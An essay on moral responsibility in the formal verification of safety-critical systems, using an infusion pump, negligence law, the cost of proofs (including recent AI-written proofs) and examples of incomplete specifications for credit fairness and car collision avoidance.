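# Moral Responsibility in the Formal Verification of Safety-Critical and Autonomous Systems

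## What a proof about a computer system shows, and what it means to be responsible

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a computer system meets a written specification in every case the model allows. Engineers apply it to processor circuits, communication protocols, compilers and operating-system kernels, and to safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people. Moral responsibility is the relation between people and what they do, or fail to do, that makes praise or blame appropriate. A proof changes what the makers of a dangerous system can know about it before it hurts anyone, and so may change what they owe to the people who depend on the system and what others can fairly blame them for afterwards.

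### Testing and proof

The usual way to find out whether a program works is to run it. A tester picks some inputs, compares the results with the expected ones, and fixes the program when they differ. After enough successes, the tester starts to believe that the program will always work.

The number of possible inputs counts against that belief. A program that takes a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a machine running a million tests a second can get through in a little over an hour. With a second 32-bit number, the same machine would need more than half a million years. In *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none, so confidence in a program has to come from reasoning about its text. However, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*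 points out that tests do amount to a proof when the possible inputs are few enough to try them all. Dijkstra also worried about the size of programs. If a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, the whole works with a probability of at most p to the power N. A program with a hundred parts, each with a 99 per cent chance of being correct, therefore has at most about a 37 per cent chance of working.

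A proof about a system needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Each requirement in the specification is called a property. Ordinary language is seldom precise enough for this. In *The Use of Formal Methods*, Ladkin takes the requirement that nobody shut the door after the horse has bolted. It is unclear which door is meant if there are two, and whether a horse that is only halfway out has bolted. Somebody has to settle both points before a proof can begin.

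The proof also needs a system model, a mathematical description of the states the system can be in and the steps it can take between them. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) describes classical verification as determining whether the model satisfies the formula that expresses the property.

There are two main ways to do this. In theorem proving, a person, now with much help from software, derives the property from axioms by fixed rules of inference. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall in *Model Checking* that the early proofs, done by hand, were tedious and that even a short program might need a long one. In model checking, which researchers in the United States and France developed independently in the early 1980s, a program instead searches all the states of a finite model. If some path leads to a violation, the program prints that path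 as a counterexample, which engineers value for finding bugs. The main difficulty is that the number of states grows very quickly. Ten components with ten states each can combine in ten billion ways, and much of the field's research has gone into coping with this "state explosion".

A proof checker is a program that accepts a finished proof only if every step follows by a permitted rule. Some verification tools produce a certificate along with a positive result. Baier and colleagues note that other people can use the certificate to check the result independently of the process that found it.

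### A proved pump and a dead child

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose the makers of one such pump regard ten units an hour as the most that any patient should get, and write this line into its software:

```
rate := min(requested, 10)
```

Here `requested` is what the nurse types in, `min` picks the smaller of two numbers, and `:=` stores the result under the name `rate`. The makers want to prove that the rate never exceeds 10.

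The standard notation for such claims dates from October 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced what people now call the Hoare triple. It consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition, and it means that if the precondition is true before the program starts, the postcondition will be true when the program finishes. In the modern style of writing, the pump's triple is:

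```
{true} rate := min(requested, 10) {rate ≤ 10}
```

The precondition `true` always holds, so the triple assumes nothing about what the nurse types.

The proof starts with Hoare's axiom of assignment, under which whatever is to be true of a variable after an assignment must be true beforehand of the expression assigned to it. Replacing `rate` with `min(requested, 10)` in the postcondition gives `min(requested, 10) ≤ 10`, which is always true because the smaller of two numbers is never larger than either. Hoare's rule of consequence allows any condition that implies this inequality to serve as the precondition. Because the inequality holds whatever the nurse types, `true` is enough. The proof covers every number, including any a tester might have tried, such as 3, 10, 11 or 5,000.

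It holds on two provisos, both of which Hoare stated. One is that the machine obeys the axioms, and computers differ in such elementary matters as what happens on adding one to the largest number they can store. The other is that the program finishes. Hoare's own worked example divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction, and its proof needs no precondition at all; yet if the divisor is zero, the program goes on subtracting zero for ever. The triple is still true, because it concerns only runs that end. The pump's one line ends at once, so it escapes this trouble. (Whether the motor then delivers what the variable `rate` records is a matter of the world outside the model.)

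The same pump could be connected to a small child whose limit is 2 units an hour. If the nurse means to enter 0.8 but enters 8, the pump checks 8 against 10, stores it, and delivers four times the child's limit until the child dies. Every step of the proof is correct, but the limit in the theorem is 10, which is too high for this child.

Hoare's axiom can even locate the child's protection, such as it was. For the rate to end up no higher than 2, the same substitution requires `min(requested, 10) ≤ 2`, and that holds exactly when the request is itself no higher than 2. So this is a theorem too:

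```
{requested ≤ 2} rate := min(requested, 10) {rate ≤ 2}
```

The pump is safe for the child as long as the nurse never requests too high a rate, but the code adds no protection. A better line would be `rate := min(requested, limit)`, with a limit set for each patient. Its proof would be just as short, and the child's safety would then depend on whoever enters the limit.

Real "smart" pumps work somewhat like this. Hospitals load them with drug libraries, which hold dose limits for each drug, and the pump warns or stops when an entry falls outside those limits. Hospital Prescriber's Letter's *Safe Use of Smart Pumps* lists errors that such a pump may still miss, including a wrong dose within the programmed limits and the right drug chosen from the intensive-care library for a patient on an ordinary ward. Staff can also program a pump outside the library, as in the Joint Commission's *Sentinel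 Event Alert 63*, where a worker on a busy floor does this, enters the wrong flow rate and seriously injures a patient. In a case that NursingCenter (2018) reported, a nurse used a calculation function instead of the library and picked minutes instead of hours. The pump ran at 148 millilitres an hour instead of 2.5 for several hours without a dose warning, though the patient came to no harm. Nothing on the screen indicated that the pump was outside its protected mode, so the nurse may well have thought the limits were on. The pump could have met its specification in each of these cases.

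Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. Verification establishes whether the system meets its specification. Validation is the judgement whether the specification is what people need, which a proof against that specification cannot settle. Hoare's paper already contains this distinction. He wrote that the most important property of a program is whether it accomplishes its user's intentions, and that his techniques apply if someone can describe those intentions rigorously. Ladkin adds that obtaining the safety requirements is not usually a matter of translation. No procedure turns "do not harm the patient" into `rate ≤ 10`, because choosing that limit requires knowledge about patients. Ladkin lists inadequate requirements among the ways a company can have "used formal methods" and still have no assurance about its software, along with a design that changed after the check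 and a faulty compiler.

### Two senses of responsibility

After the child's death, people will ask who was responsible, and they may mean either of two kinds of responsibility. One is forward-looking responsibility, which *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) defines as an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about. Anyone who ascribes it takes a point of view from which the outcome is still open.

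Seeing to something requires less than guaranteeing it. Following the philosopher Robert Goodin, van de Poel and Sand take it to require that people satisfy themselves that some process is at work that will bring about the result, check on the process from time to time, and change it when it no longer looks adequate. Their example is the director of a public transport company, who sees to passengers' safety by hiring qualified drivers, buying safe vehicles and arranging regular inspections. If a storm or a terrorist attack kills passengers anyway, the director has still fully met the responsibility. A pump maker who checked nothing has not met it, even if by luck the outcome is good.

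A proof can be part of such a process. The theorem gives the person who must ensure that a pump does not overdose patients very strong grounds for confidence on one point. That person still has to find out whether 10 is the right number for the patients who will use the pump, and whether it stays right when the hospital moves pumps between wards.

Backward-looking responsibility concerns what has already happened. It includes blameworthiness, accountability (an obligation to explain one's part in what occurred) and liability (an obligation to put it right). Van de Poel and Sand show that a person can be accountable or liable without being blameworthy. Someone who suddenly slaps a friend owes the friend an explanation. If a seizure moved the arm, the person isn't to blame, but the friend was still right to demand an explanation, and if the friend is hurt, it still seems right that the person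 should call a doctor. The child's parents can likewise demand an account from the pump's makers without first showing that the makers did wrong. A valid proof would be part of that account, but it wouldn't explain why the limit was 10, which is what the parents most want to know.

### When blame is fair

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share: the person's actions helped cause the outcome, the person knew or could consider the possible consequences, and the person was free to act without compulsion.

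Causal contributions are hard to trace when many people build and run a system. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and a poor response to accident reports all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame a single person. It is also not enough to ask whether the harm would have happened without a given person. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a substance into a lake, and any two of the portions are enough to poison it. The lake would still be poisonous without any one person's act, yet all three seem responsible. Van de Poel and Sand suggest it may be enough that the person's act makes the difference in some possible scenario, but admit that this condition may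 be too weak.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the example of John, who presses what he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John's mistake seems to excuse him, unless it is itself his fault, say because he threw away the instructions unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance does not excuse, at least not completely, but they disagree about what makes it culpable. On a strict view, John must have known when he threw the instructions away that he was doing wrong and might be leaving himself ignorant of something important. Others require only that he was able to find out, or that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. On the strict view, an engineer who wrote `rate ≤ 10` and never thought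 of children is culpable only if he or she knowingly skipped the question of who was going to use the pump. On a less demanding view, it may be enough that a reasonable engineer would have asked.

Van de Poel and Sand adopt the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's concept of guidance control. An agent has guidance control when the action comes from the agent's own capacity to respond to reasons and the outcome responds in the right way to the action. This does not require the power to bring about any outcome the agent likes. A programmer who can only implement a dose limit that the client has fixed has less control over it than the client does, though perhaps enough to object. When everyone involved seems to fail at least one condition for responsibility, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap, a harm for which seemingly nobody can fairly be held responsible.

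Verification researchers have borrowed the distinction between forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility for a narrower purpose. In an example from Baier and colleagues, a train must not reach a closed platform, and three people control the switches. Alice can keep the train away by herself, while Bob and Charlie can do so only together. To calculate their shares of responsibility, the researchers consider the three joining a team one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and count how often each person's arrival first enables the team to guarantee safety. Alice's arrival does so in four orders, Bob's in one and Charlie's in one, so Alice's share is two thirds and the others have a sixth each. Researchers can also apply the method to a counterexample, to look back at who could have prevented it. These shares measure power over the outcome. A module of code can have a large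 share, but blaming it would make no sense because it has neither knowledge nor reasons.

Moral responsibility depends on what people did, knew and could control, regardless of the rules. Professional responsibility comes with a role, so an engineer has duties of competence and candour that a bystander does not. Legal responsibility meets the need to assess liability and compensate people who have been harmed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility*.

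The pump raises three questions that recur wherever people verify dangerous systems. Did its makers owe anyone a proof, given what proofs cost and what else the money could have bought? Once they had the proof, did responsibility pass to the nurse, whose entry now had to be right, or did the makers still have a duty that the word "proved" hid from the hospital? And who should have chosen the number 10, which defined "safe" for every patient on the pump, including a child whom the choice left out?

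## Deciding whether a proof is owed

In *When Formal Systems Kill*, Abramson and Pike (2011) asked ethicists to consider whether anyone ought to prove a program correct. Philosophers had written very little on this question, and much more on whether such a proof is possible. Abramson was at Dalhousie University and Pike at Galois, a company that does formal verification.

### Why a program is unlike a bridge

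Abramson and Pike start from the philosopher John Haugeland's definition of a computer as an "automatic formal system". Such a system manipulates symbols by formal rules, much as a player moves pieces in a game. It is digital, so its results are exact and repeatable, and each computation is finite, requiring neither endless time nor a magical source of answers. Anything that meets these conditions is a physical version of a mathematical object, so a proof about the object also holds for the machine if the hardware is sound and people use the machine as intended. Abramson and Pike claim only that such proofs are possible in principle, since no general method can settle every property of every formal system.

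Bridges and aircraft are continuous systems, so a small change to the shape of a wing has a small effect on how it flies. Engineers can therefore allow for what they do not know by building in a margin, such as making a wing strong enough to bear one and a half times the load they expect. Software has no such margin, because changing a single 1 to a 0 can reverse what a program does. Abramson and Pike compare this to a missing bolt turning an American aircraft carrier into a Soviet submarine. In the pump's one line of code, writing `max` instead of `min` would turn the ceiling of 10 into a floor.

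They conclude that the safety of computers differs in kind from that of other products. Tests of a bridge yield only probabilities, while verification can yield certainty about a program, given its specification and some assumptions about its surroundings. These conditions weaken the claim considerably, as they partly acknowledge. The computers that control an airliner can tolerate a limited number of hardware faults, and a proof about them assumes that no more will occur. Whether that assumption holds is a matter of probability, so the safety of the aircraft is too. Even so, verification could have let the pump's makers rule out a whole class of mistakes before they connected a single patient. That makes it worth asking whether they had a duty to do so, but it doesn't establish one.

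Abramson and Pike describe what they call the formal methods dilemma. If formal methods are a best practice of software engineering, an engineer who leaves them out is negligent or incompetent. But formal methods are beyond the ability of typical software engineers or take too much time, so they cannot be a best practice.

Abramson and Pike report that most verification researchers take a middle position. These researchers recommend proof for safety-critical systems, accept that people will weigh it against its cost, and would call it a moral imperative in only a few circumstances. Abramson and Pike liken this to a car buyer's decision that anti-lock brakes are not worth the extra money. It's not a very good comparison, because the car buyer will bear the risk, whereas the patient on the pump had no part in deciding what its makers would pay for.

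Abramson and Pike leave the dilemma unresolved and say outright that they have no airtight case for a duty. They want a public debate like the one in medical ethics from the late 1960s, which moved doctors away from paternalism. In an earlier talk, also called *When Formal Systems Kill*, Pike and Abramson (2007) had left open under what conditions people should prove systems correct and which obligations require it.

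By then, Bowen (2000) had stated a firmer principle in *The Ethics of Safety-Critical Systems*, that it is unethical to develop safety-related software without following the best practice available. He did not think this always required proof. In his view, writing a formal specification reduces errors cheaply and may even save money, while verifying the program against it is expensive but may be worth the cost when a failure would kill people. He also warned against using any technique for show. In his experience of checking proofs by machine, most theorems were correct but most hand proofs were wrong. He held that proof should not replace testing, though it may reduce how much testing is necessary. Bowen's principle therefore does not resolve the dilemma, because someone still has to determine whether proof belongs to the best practice available. One reason to think it does is that testing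 cannot provide enough assurance for the most dangerous systems.

### What testing cannot reach

A figure often quoted for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, or 10⁻⁹ an hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

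How long would a test have to run to show that a system is this good? Suppose that failures come at random at a constant rate of λ an hour. The chance of getting through t hours without one is then e^(−λt). The tester wants a test that a system with a rate as bad as λ would probably fail. If α is the chance that such a system passes anyway, then:

```
e^(−λt) = α
t = ln(1/α) / λ
```

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3. With λ at 10⁻⁹, the test must run for about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. Running a thousand copies side by side reduces this to 342 years.

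In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) did a similar calculation for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, a rate ten times lower. Even with 10,000 copies on test, they would expect the first failure after 114 years, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini also examined the obvious shortcuts. One is to remove bugs as they appear, measure how fast the program is improving and extrapolate. For a program from an earlier experiment, this method predicted that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Another shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail independently once in a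 million runs, two will hardly ever fail together. But when the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are difficult, so where one team makes a mistake, another is likely to as well.

The strongest argument for a duty to prove is that anyone who makes people's lives depend on a system that must almost never fail should have good grounds for believing that it almost never will. Testing cannot supply those grounds, and a proof at least covers every case. When the permitted failure rate is 10⁻⁹, makers who have only successful tests have not seen to anyone's safety in van de Poel and Sand's sense.

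Showing that testing cannot establish very high reliability does not show that proof can. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that proofs can contain errors, and that they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings rather than to the product itself. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but judged that they did not yet do so for any. According to Butler and Finelli, an experiment could not determine whether proof does better than rival methods at these reliability levels, because it would require the same impossibly long tests.

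Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. They proposed to treat a proof as evidence for the probability that a program has no faults. On this view, small doubts matter a great deal. If an engineer is 99.9 per cent sure that a verified program is perfect, and believes that otherwise it will fail about once in 100,000 hours, the engineer should expect 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, which is ten times too many.

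The argument supports a duty to obtain better evidence than tests can give, and proof is a leading candidate. It applies only where designers have made so much depend on software. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, as Littlewood and Strigini described them in 1993, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate systems had to provide the rest of the protection. Testing is practical at that level, because about 30,000 trial demands without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the software meets it. Bowen likewise recommends backup systems that are as simple as possible. A pump depends much less on its software if a mechanical part, such as a valve, physically limits the flow, and its makers might meet their duty by fitting one.

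### What a proof costs

For a long time, the strongest argument against requiring a proof was its cost. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, or minimal operating system core. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that, as of 2009, proving its 8,700 lines of C code correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day per line of code. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs. For most systems, he writes, bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs needed to remove them. He adds that users, not developers, bear the cost of bugs. A pump maker that compares only its own costs therefore ignores the harm that bugs cause patients.

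Trustworthy Systems, the group that built the seL4 kernel, thought verification was less expensive than it looked. It puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including the design and much new research, and estimates that doing it again would take fewer than ten. By an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line, conventional certification to a high security level would have cost about $8.7 million and given less assurance. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts seL4 at under $400 a line, excluding one-off spending on tools. A comparable kernel with no assurance had still cost a third to a half as much. These estimates come from people with an interest in showing that proof is affordable, and seL4, at 8,700 lines, is a small program. Even so, they suggest that "too time-intensive" was a better excuse for ordinary software than for the small critical core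 of a medical device.

Safety engineers disagreed about this. *Professional Opinion on Skills with Formal Description Languages* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014) collected replies from a mailing list on system safety. Knight, who had run the 27-version experiment, wrote that he told his students formal techniques would help keep them out of court, because they were the state of the art. He also cited evidence that they were cheaper than informal alternatives. But Michael Tempest, who had spent some 15 years at a firm making airborne military systems, had worked with programmers who understood and liked formal methods yet could not apply them cost-effectively. Bertrand Ricque, who chaired the French standards committee for functional safety, found that most engineers on a fairly critical project did not see why they needed logical reasoning to refine a specification into a more detailed one. If Knight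 was right, proof was already best practice in 2014, but it was out of reach if the colleagues Tempest and Ricque described were typical.

Formal verification became cheaper in 2026. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes the field as having long been too expensive for almost everyone. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) presented over three million lines of proof about the encryption in the messaging app Signal. It is now hard to maintain that proofs inherently take too long or that only a few hundred people can obtain them.

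The dilemma also rested on what typical engineers can do, and some of that difficulty remains. Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the hard part, which still takes expertise but far less work than writing a proof by hand. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that the bottleneck has already moved to specifications, models and assumptions, though they write for a company that sells help with these. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made verification mainstream but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is verified, since verified systems can still have bugs.

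Engineers could once justify not having a proof by saying they couldn't get one. Now their only excuse may be that they don't know exactly what to prove. That excuse is much weaker, because someone who can't say which doses of a drug are dangerous can't properly test the pump that delivers it either.

### Burden, risk and custom

Negligence law has a well-known way to weigh a precaution's benefit against its burden. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

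For a proof, P must be the amount by which the proof lowers the probability of a death, because the proof does not reduce other risks. In a hypothetical example, a pump has 10,000 lines of software. A proof would remove a 2 per cent chance that a programming error kills one patient during the product's life, and the loss is valued at $10 million. The old cost of a proof is $400 a line, roughly the seL4 rate, and the new cost is $10 a line, including the specification.

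| | Old cost of proof | New cost of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Burden, B | $4,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss avoided, P × L | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Negligent to leave it out? | No | Yes |
| Value of P at which the answer changes | 40 per cent | 1 per cent |

The pump, the patients and the danger are the same in both columns. A maker who reasonably decided against a proof in 2009 could be negligent for making the same decision about the same pump now.

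Nobody knows P. By the formula for test times, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a fatal error over the life of the product is below 1 per cent would take almost 300 times as many failure-free hours as all the pumps together will ever run. Even showing that it is below 40 per cent would take nearly six times the pumps' total running hours. The makers therefore have to judge P from experience with similar pumps and from how carefully they worked, and they have a strong incentive to judge it low. Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he shows that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and argues that measuring it helps to demonstrate that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", the British test for safety. He thinks developers who merely follow a standard may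 miss chances to reduce risk.

Hand had rejected industry custom as a defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radio receivers had missed the storm warnings and lost their barges, and the owners argued that tugs did not generally carry such sets. Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available device, and that the courts decide what care requires. In a mailing-list message that Buday (2018) quotes in *proofs*, the safety engineer Martyn Thomas wrote that the software industry won't accept that formal specifications are necessary, and that its customers let it get away with this. After *Hooper*, the fact that nobody else in the industry proves software may explain why a company has no proof, but it does not excuse the company. The case also bears on the dilemma, because it makes what typical engineers can do matter less than what their employer could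 reasonably have bought or hired. But radio sets were cheap, so *Hooper* gives little help against a maker who faced a bill of $4 million.

Abramson and Pike recall that verification specialists had expected lawsuits for more than twenty years in which a court would find that best practice included formal methods and that companies not using them were negligent. By 2011 this had not happened, and companies had adopted the methods more for financial reasons than for legal or ethical ones. Intel hired formal methods experts after a fault in its Pentium chip, found in 1994, cost it about half a billion dollars.

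Hand's rule is a test of legal negligence, and some will think it a poor guide to morals because it lets a company trade a stranger's life against its own savings. Abramson and Pike mention the Ford Pinto, whose maker knew the design was unsafe and weighed the cost of settling lawsuits against the cost of a recall. The pump's makers are in a different position as long as they know of no fault and are deciding how hard to look for one. They can't look forever, so they have to compare costs in some way. But it matters morally whose costs they count and whether they would be willing to explain the calculation to a patient.

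Another reply, made on the patients' behalf, is that the money might save more lives elsewhere. In the invented example, $4 million spent on the proof prevents 0.02 deaths on average. If spending the same sum on dose limits set for each patient would prevent two deaths, insisting on the proof would be a serious mistake. This reply is good only if the makers then spend the money on dose limits rather than keep it. It is also much weaker if the proof costs $100,000, because $3.9 million of the $4 million would be left for the limits.

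A proof of the wrong property doesn't help, however little it costs. For the child on the pump, P in Hand's rule is zero, so protecting the child can't justify the proof at any price. A duty to prove something, without a duty to find out what is worth proving, would be easy to satisfy and would protect hardly anyone.

### Refusing the work

The dilemma assumes that the system will be built. If a proof is impossible, the engineer is excused from providing one, but that alone does not justify going ahead without it. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini set out the choices: deploy the system with limited confidence that it is safe enough, don't deploy it, or set a lower requirement and defend it openly as a political decision about acceptable risk. In their view aviation had done none of these properly. They summarised its software standard as requiring a very low probability of failure, stating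 that nobody can demonstrate it, and accepting an insufficient method instead. *Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, as admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had nevertheless certified.

The software engineer David Parnas resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, because he believed nobody would ever have good reason to trust its software. He did not object to military work as such and had long been a consultant to the US Navy. He argued that the designers could not write a reliable specification because they could not know what the attacking missiles and decoys would be like. They also could not test the system under realistic conditions before it was needed in a war, and would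 have no time to correct it during the battle. In his view, proof could not make up for this, because there was no adequate specification to prove the program against and the program would in any case be far too large.

Others on the panel thought a looser, less centralised design would make the software manageable, and supporters of the programme argued that even an imperfect shield might deter an attack. The public had been promised a shield that would let both sides give up their missiles, and Parnas thought one that nobody could trust would not do that. *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1987) addressed colleagues who shared his doubts but took the research money because, they said, the government would spend it anyway. He held that professionals are responsible for their own actions whoever pays them, and must ask whether their work will solve the real problem.

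Only people who can bear the consequences can refuse on these terms. Bowen wants engineers at every level to be able to say that a system is impossible or dangerous to build without fearing for themselves, and he asks companies, professional bodies and governments to make that possible. On this view, a junior programmer on the pump project has a duty to speak up, and the managers are obliged to make it safe to do so.

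Refusing to build an unproved system can also lead to deaths. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. The same may be true of an unproved pump on a ward where the alternative is a tired nurse adjusting a drip by hand. Parnas could stop working on the missile shield without depriving anyone of protection they could have relied on. The pump's makers, however, have to consider the patients who would go without a pump, and may do better to build it, prove what they can, and tell the hospital what they could not prove.

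## Choosing the properties that will count as safe

Makers who want to prove what they can about a dangerous system must still choose which properties to prove. Their choice also determines what people will later count as a failure, because a system malfunctions only relative to some standard, and for a verified system that standard is usually its specification.

### How a specification defines failure

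Whether a sentence is a specification depends on how people use it, not on its wording. *Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) illustrates this with the definition of the greatest common divisor of two numbers as the largest number that divides both. In a textbook, this is only a definition. It becomes a specification if a programmer adopts it as the standard for a program, and the program then has to change if it disagrees with the definition. But if someone finds the program on a scrap of paper, runs it a few times and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors, the same sentence is a theory about the program, and any disagreement means the theory is wrong.

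Both attitudes occur within a single project. Developers interview their clients, form a theory of what the clients want and correct it when somebody objects. At some point they stop correcting the theory and treat it as the standard. Turner, borrowing a phrase from Wittgenstein, says the theory has been "hardened into a rule". He admits that the account is idealised, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* mentions that developers revise specifications, for instance when one misstates what users wanted. Still, it matters a good deal who comments before the theory becomes the standard. A nurse who points out early on that the ward also treats children is correcting a theory about an infusion pump. Later, a pump that has just overdosed a child may be working correctly by the standard, and the nurse who makes the same point is asking for the standard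 to be changed.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish two ways a product can go wrong. It "dysfunctions" if it does its job less well than people can justifiably expect of its kind. It "misfunctions" if it does its job but also has a harmful side effect, like a film camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer. Someone might object that a camera's job is to take pictures without burning anybody, so the hot camera is failing at its job. Floridi and colleagues reply that the job description would then have to exclude an unlimited number of other harms, such as smoke, noise, bad smells and interference with other appliances, so any list of them would have to end with "and so on".

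To prove a system safe, someone must first specify the properties to prove, and a list that ends in "and so on" leaves some of them unspecified. In 2008 an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start, and several thousand computers would no longer start. Few people writing a game's specification would think to require that the player's computer still work afterwards.

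Floridi and colleagues count a side effect as a misfunction only if it is avoidable, meaning that a comparable product could do the same job without it and without extraordinary effort. By this test, a petrol car that pollutes is not misfunctioning as long as there is no comparable alternative, but it may be once clean cars are widely available at a similar price. So a harm that a specification reasonably left out ten years ago may belong in it now.

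They argue that what people call a software malfunction is nearly always a design error. If a programmer means to multiply x by y but writes x + y, every copy of the program will reliably add, so no copy is worse than the others. The error is in the design, and only the designer can be responsible for it.

Taken strictly, this way of judging software has odd results. Primiero points out in *Design, Malfunction, Validity* that a program altered by malware does not malfunction, because it complies with its altered design. Other notions of error are wider. Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine fails to carry out its program, from errors of conclusion, in which it carries out the program but fails to do what people wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a 2024 proposal by Buda and Primiero that would make correctness depend partly on users,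 sellers and policy makers. A company whose verified product has hurt someone can still truthfully say that the product did not malfunction, if it uses the word in the narrow sense.

### Two small specifications and their gaps

Drechsler and Lüth (2019), in *Code is Ethics*, argue that programs never make ethical decisions. Developers make them, and the program encodes them, usually without anyone having stated them. Drechsler and Lüth recommend formal specifications as a remedy, because these are shorter and more abstract than code, so that the decisions are easier to see. Their first example is a bank that must not discriminate by where people live:

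```
∀p, q. credit(n, p) = credit(n, q)
```

Here `n` is the applicant's name, `p` and `q` are postal codes, `credit` is the most the bank will lend, and `∀` means "for all". For a given applicant, changing the postal code must never change the limit. The bank can publish this rule without revealing how it calculates the limit, which is usually a trade secret.

Imagine a bank that lends up to £10,000 to people who have held an account for at least five years and up to £2,000 to everyone else. It opened its branch in the South district only four years ago, so few people there have held an account for five years. They repay their loans as well as people in the bank's other district.

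| District | Applicants with a £10,000 limit | Applicants with a £2,000 limit | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | £8,400 |
| South | 10 | 90 | £2,800 |

The program satisfies the credit rule. An applicant with a seven-year-old account gets £10,000 whichever postal code the clerk types in, and one with a new account gets £2,000. Yet people in South can borrow on average a third as much as people in North, for a reason unrelated to whether they repay.

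A bank could also get round the rule more crudely, with a program that ignores the postal code the clerk enters, looks up the applicant's address in the bank's own records and cuts the limit for anyone living in South. The program would still satisfy the rule, because it finds the address through the name, which the rule holds fixed. The rule also would not stop a program from guessing an applicant's sex or ethnic background from the name.

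Drechsler and Lüth call their rule very basic, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished policy. But strengthening it would take facts about applicants and a judgment about fairness as well as more logic. One could require the average limits in the two districts to differ by no more than £500, and the imaginary bank would fail this requirement. Proving that a program meets it would take facts about who is going to apply, which the program does not contain. And if people with old accounts did repay more reliably, some would think the unequal averages fair and others would not, so somebody would have to decide whether to require similar averages before anyone could try to prove them.

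Their other example is a car that must never move into space where its sensors have detected an obstacle. More exactly, the area the car covers after a move must not contain any point where a sensor detected something before the move.

Suppose a car four metres long occupies the stretch of road from 0 to 4 metres. It drives forward at 10 metres a second, and the model updates its position every half second, so after one step it occupies the stretch from 5 to 9 metres. A cyclist detected at 10 metres has been riding towards the car at 4 metres a second and is now at 8 metres, so the car has hit the cyclist. The property still holds, because the cyclist's detected position, 10 metres, is not between 5 and 9. It also holds if there was a post at 4.5 metres, because the model leaves out the ground the car covers between steps. But if a van was detected at 8 metres and has since driven off to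 13, the car has violated the property without touching anything.

Drechsler and Lüth acknowledge both simplifications. A more precise version would include the ground covered during the move and limit how fast obstacles can travel. Some such limit is necessary because no car can be safe among obstacles whose movement is unrestricted.

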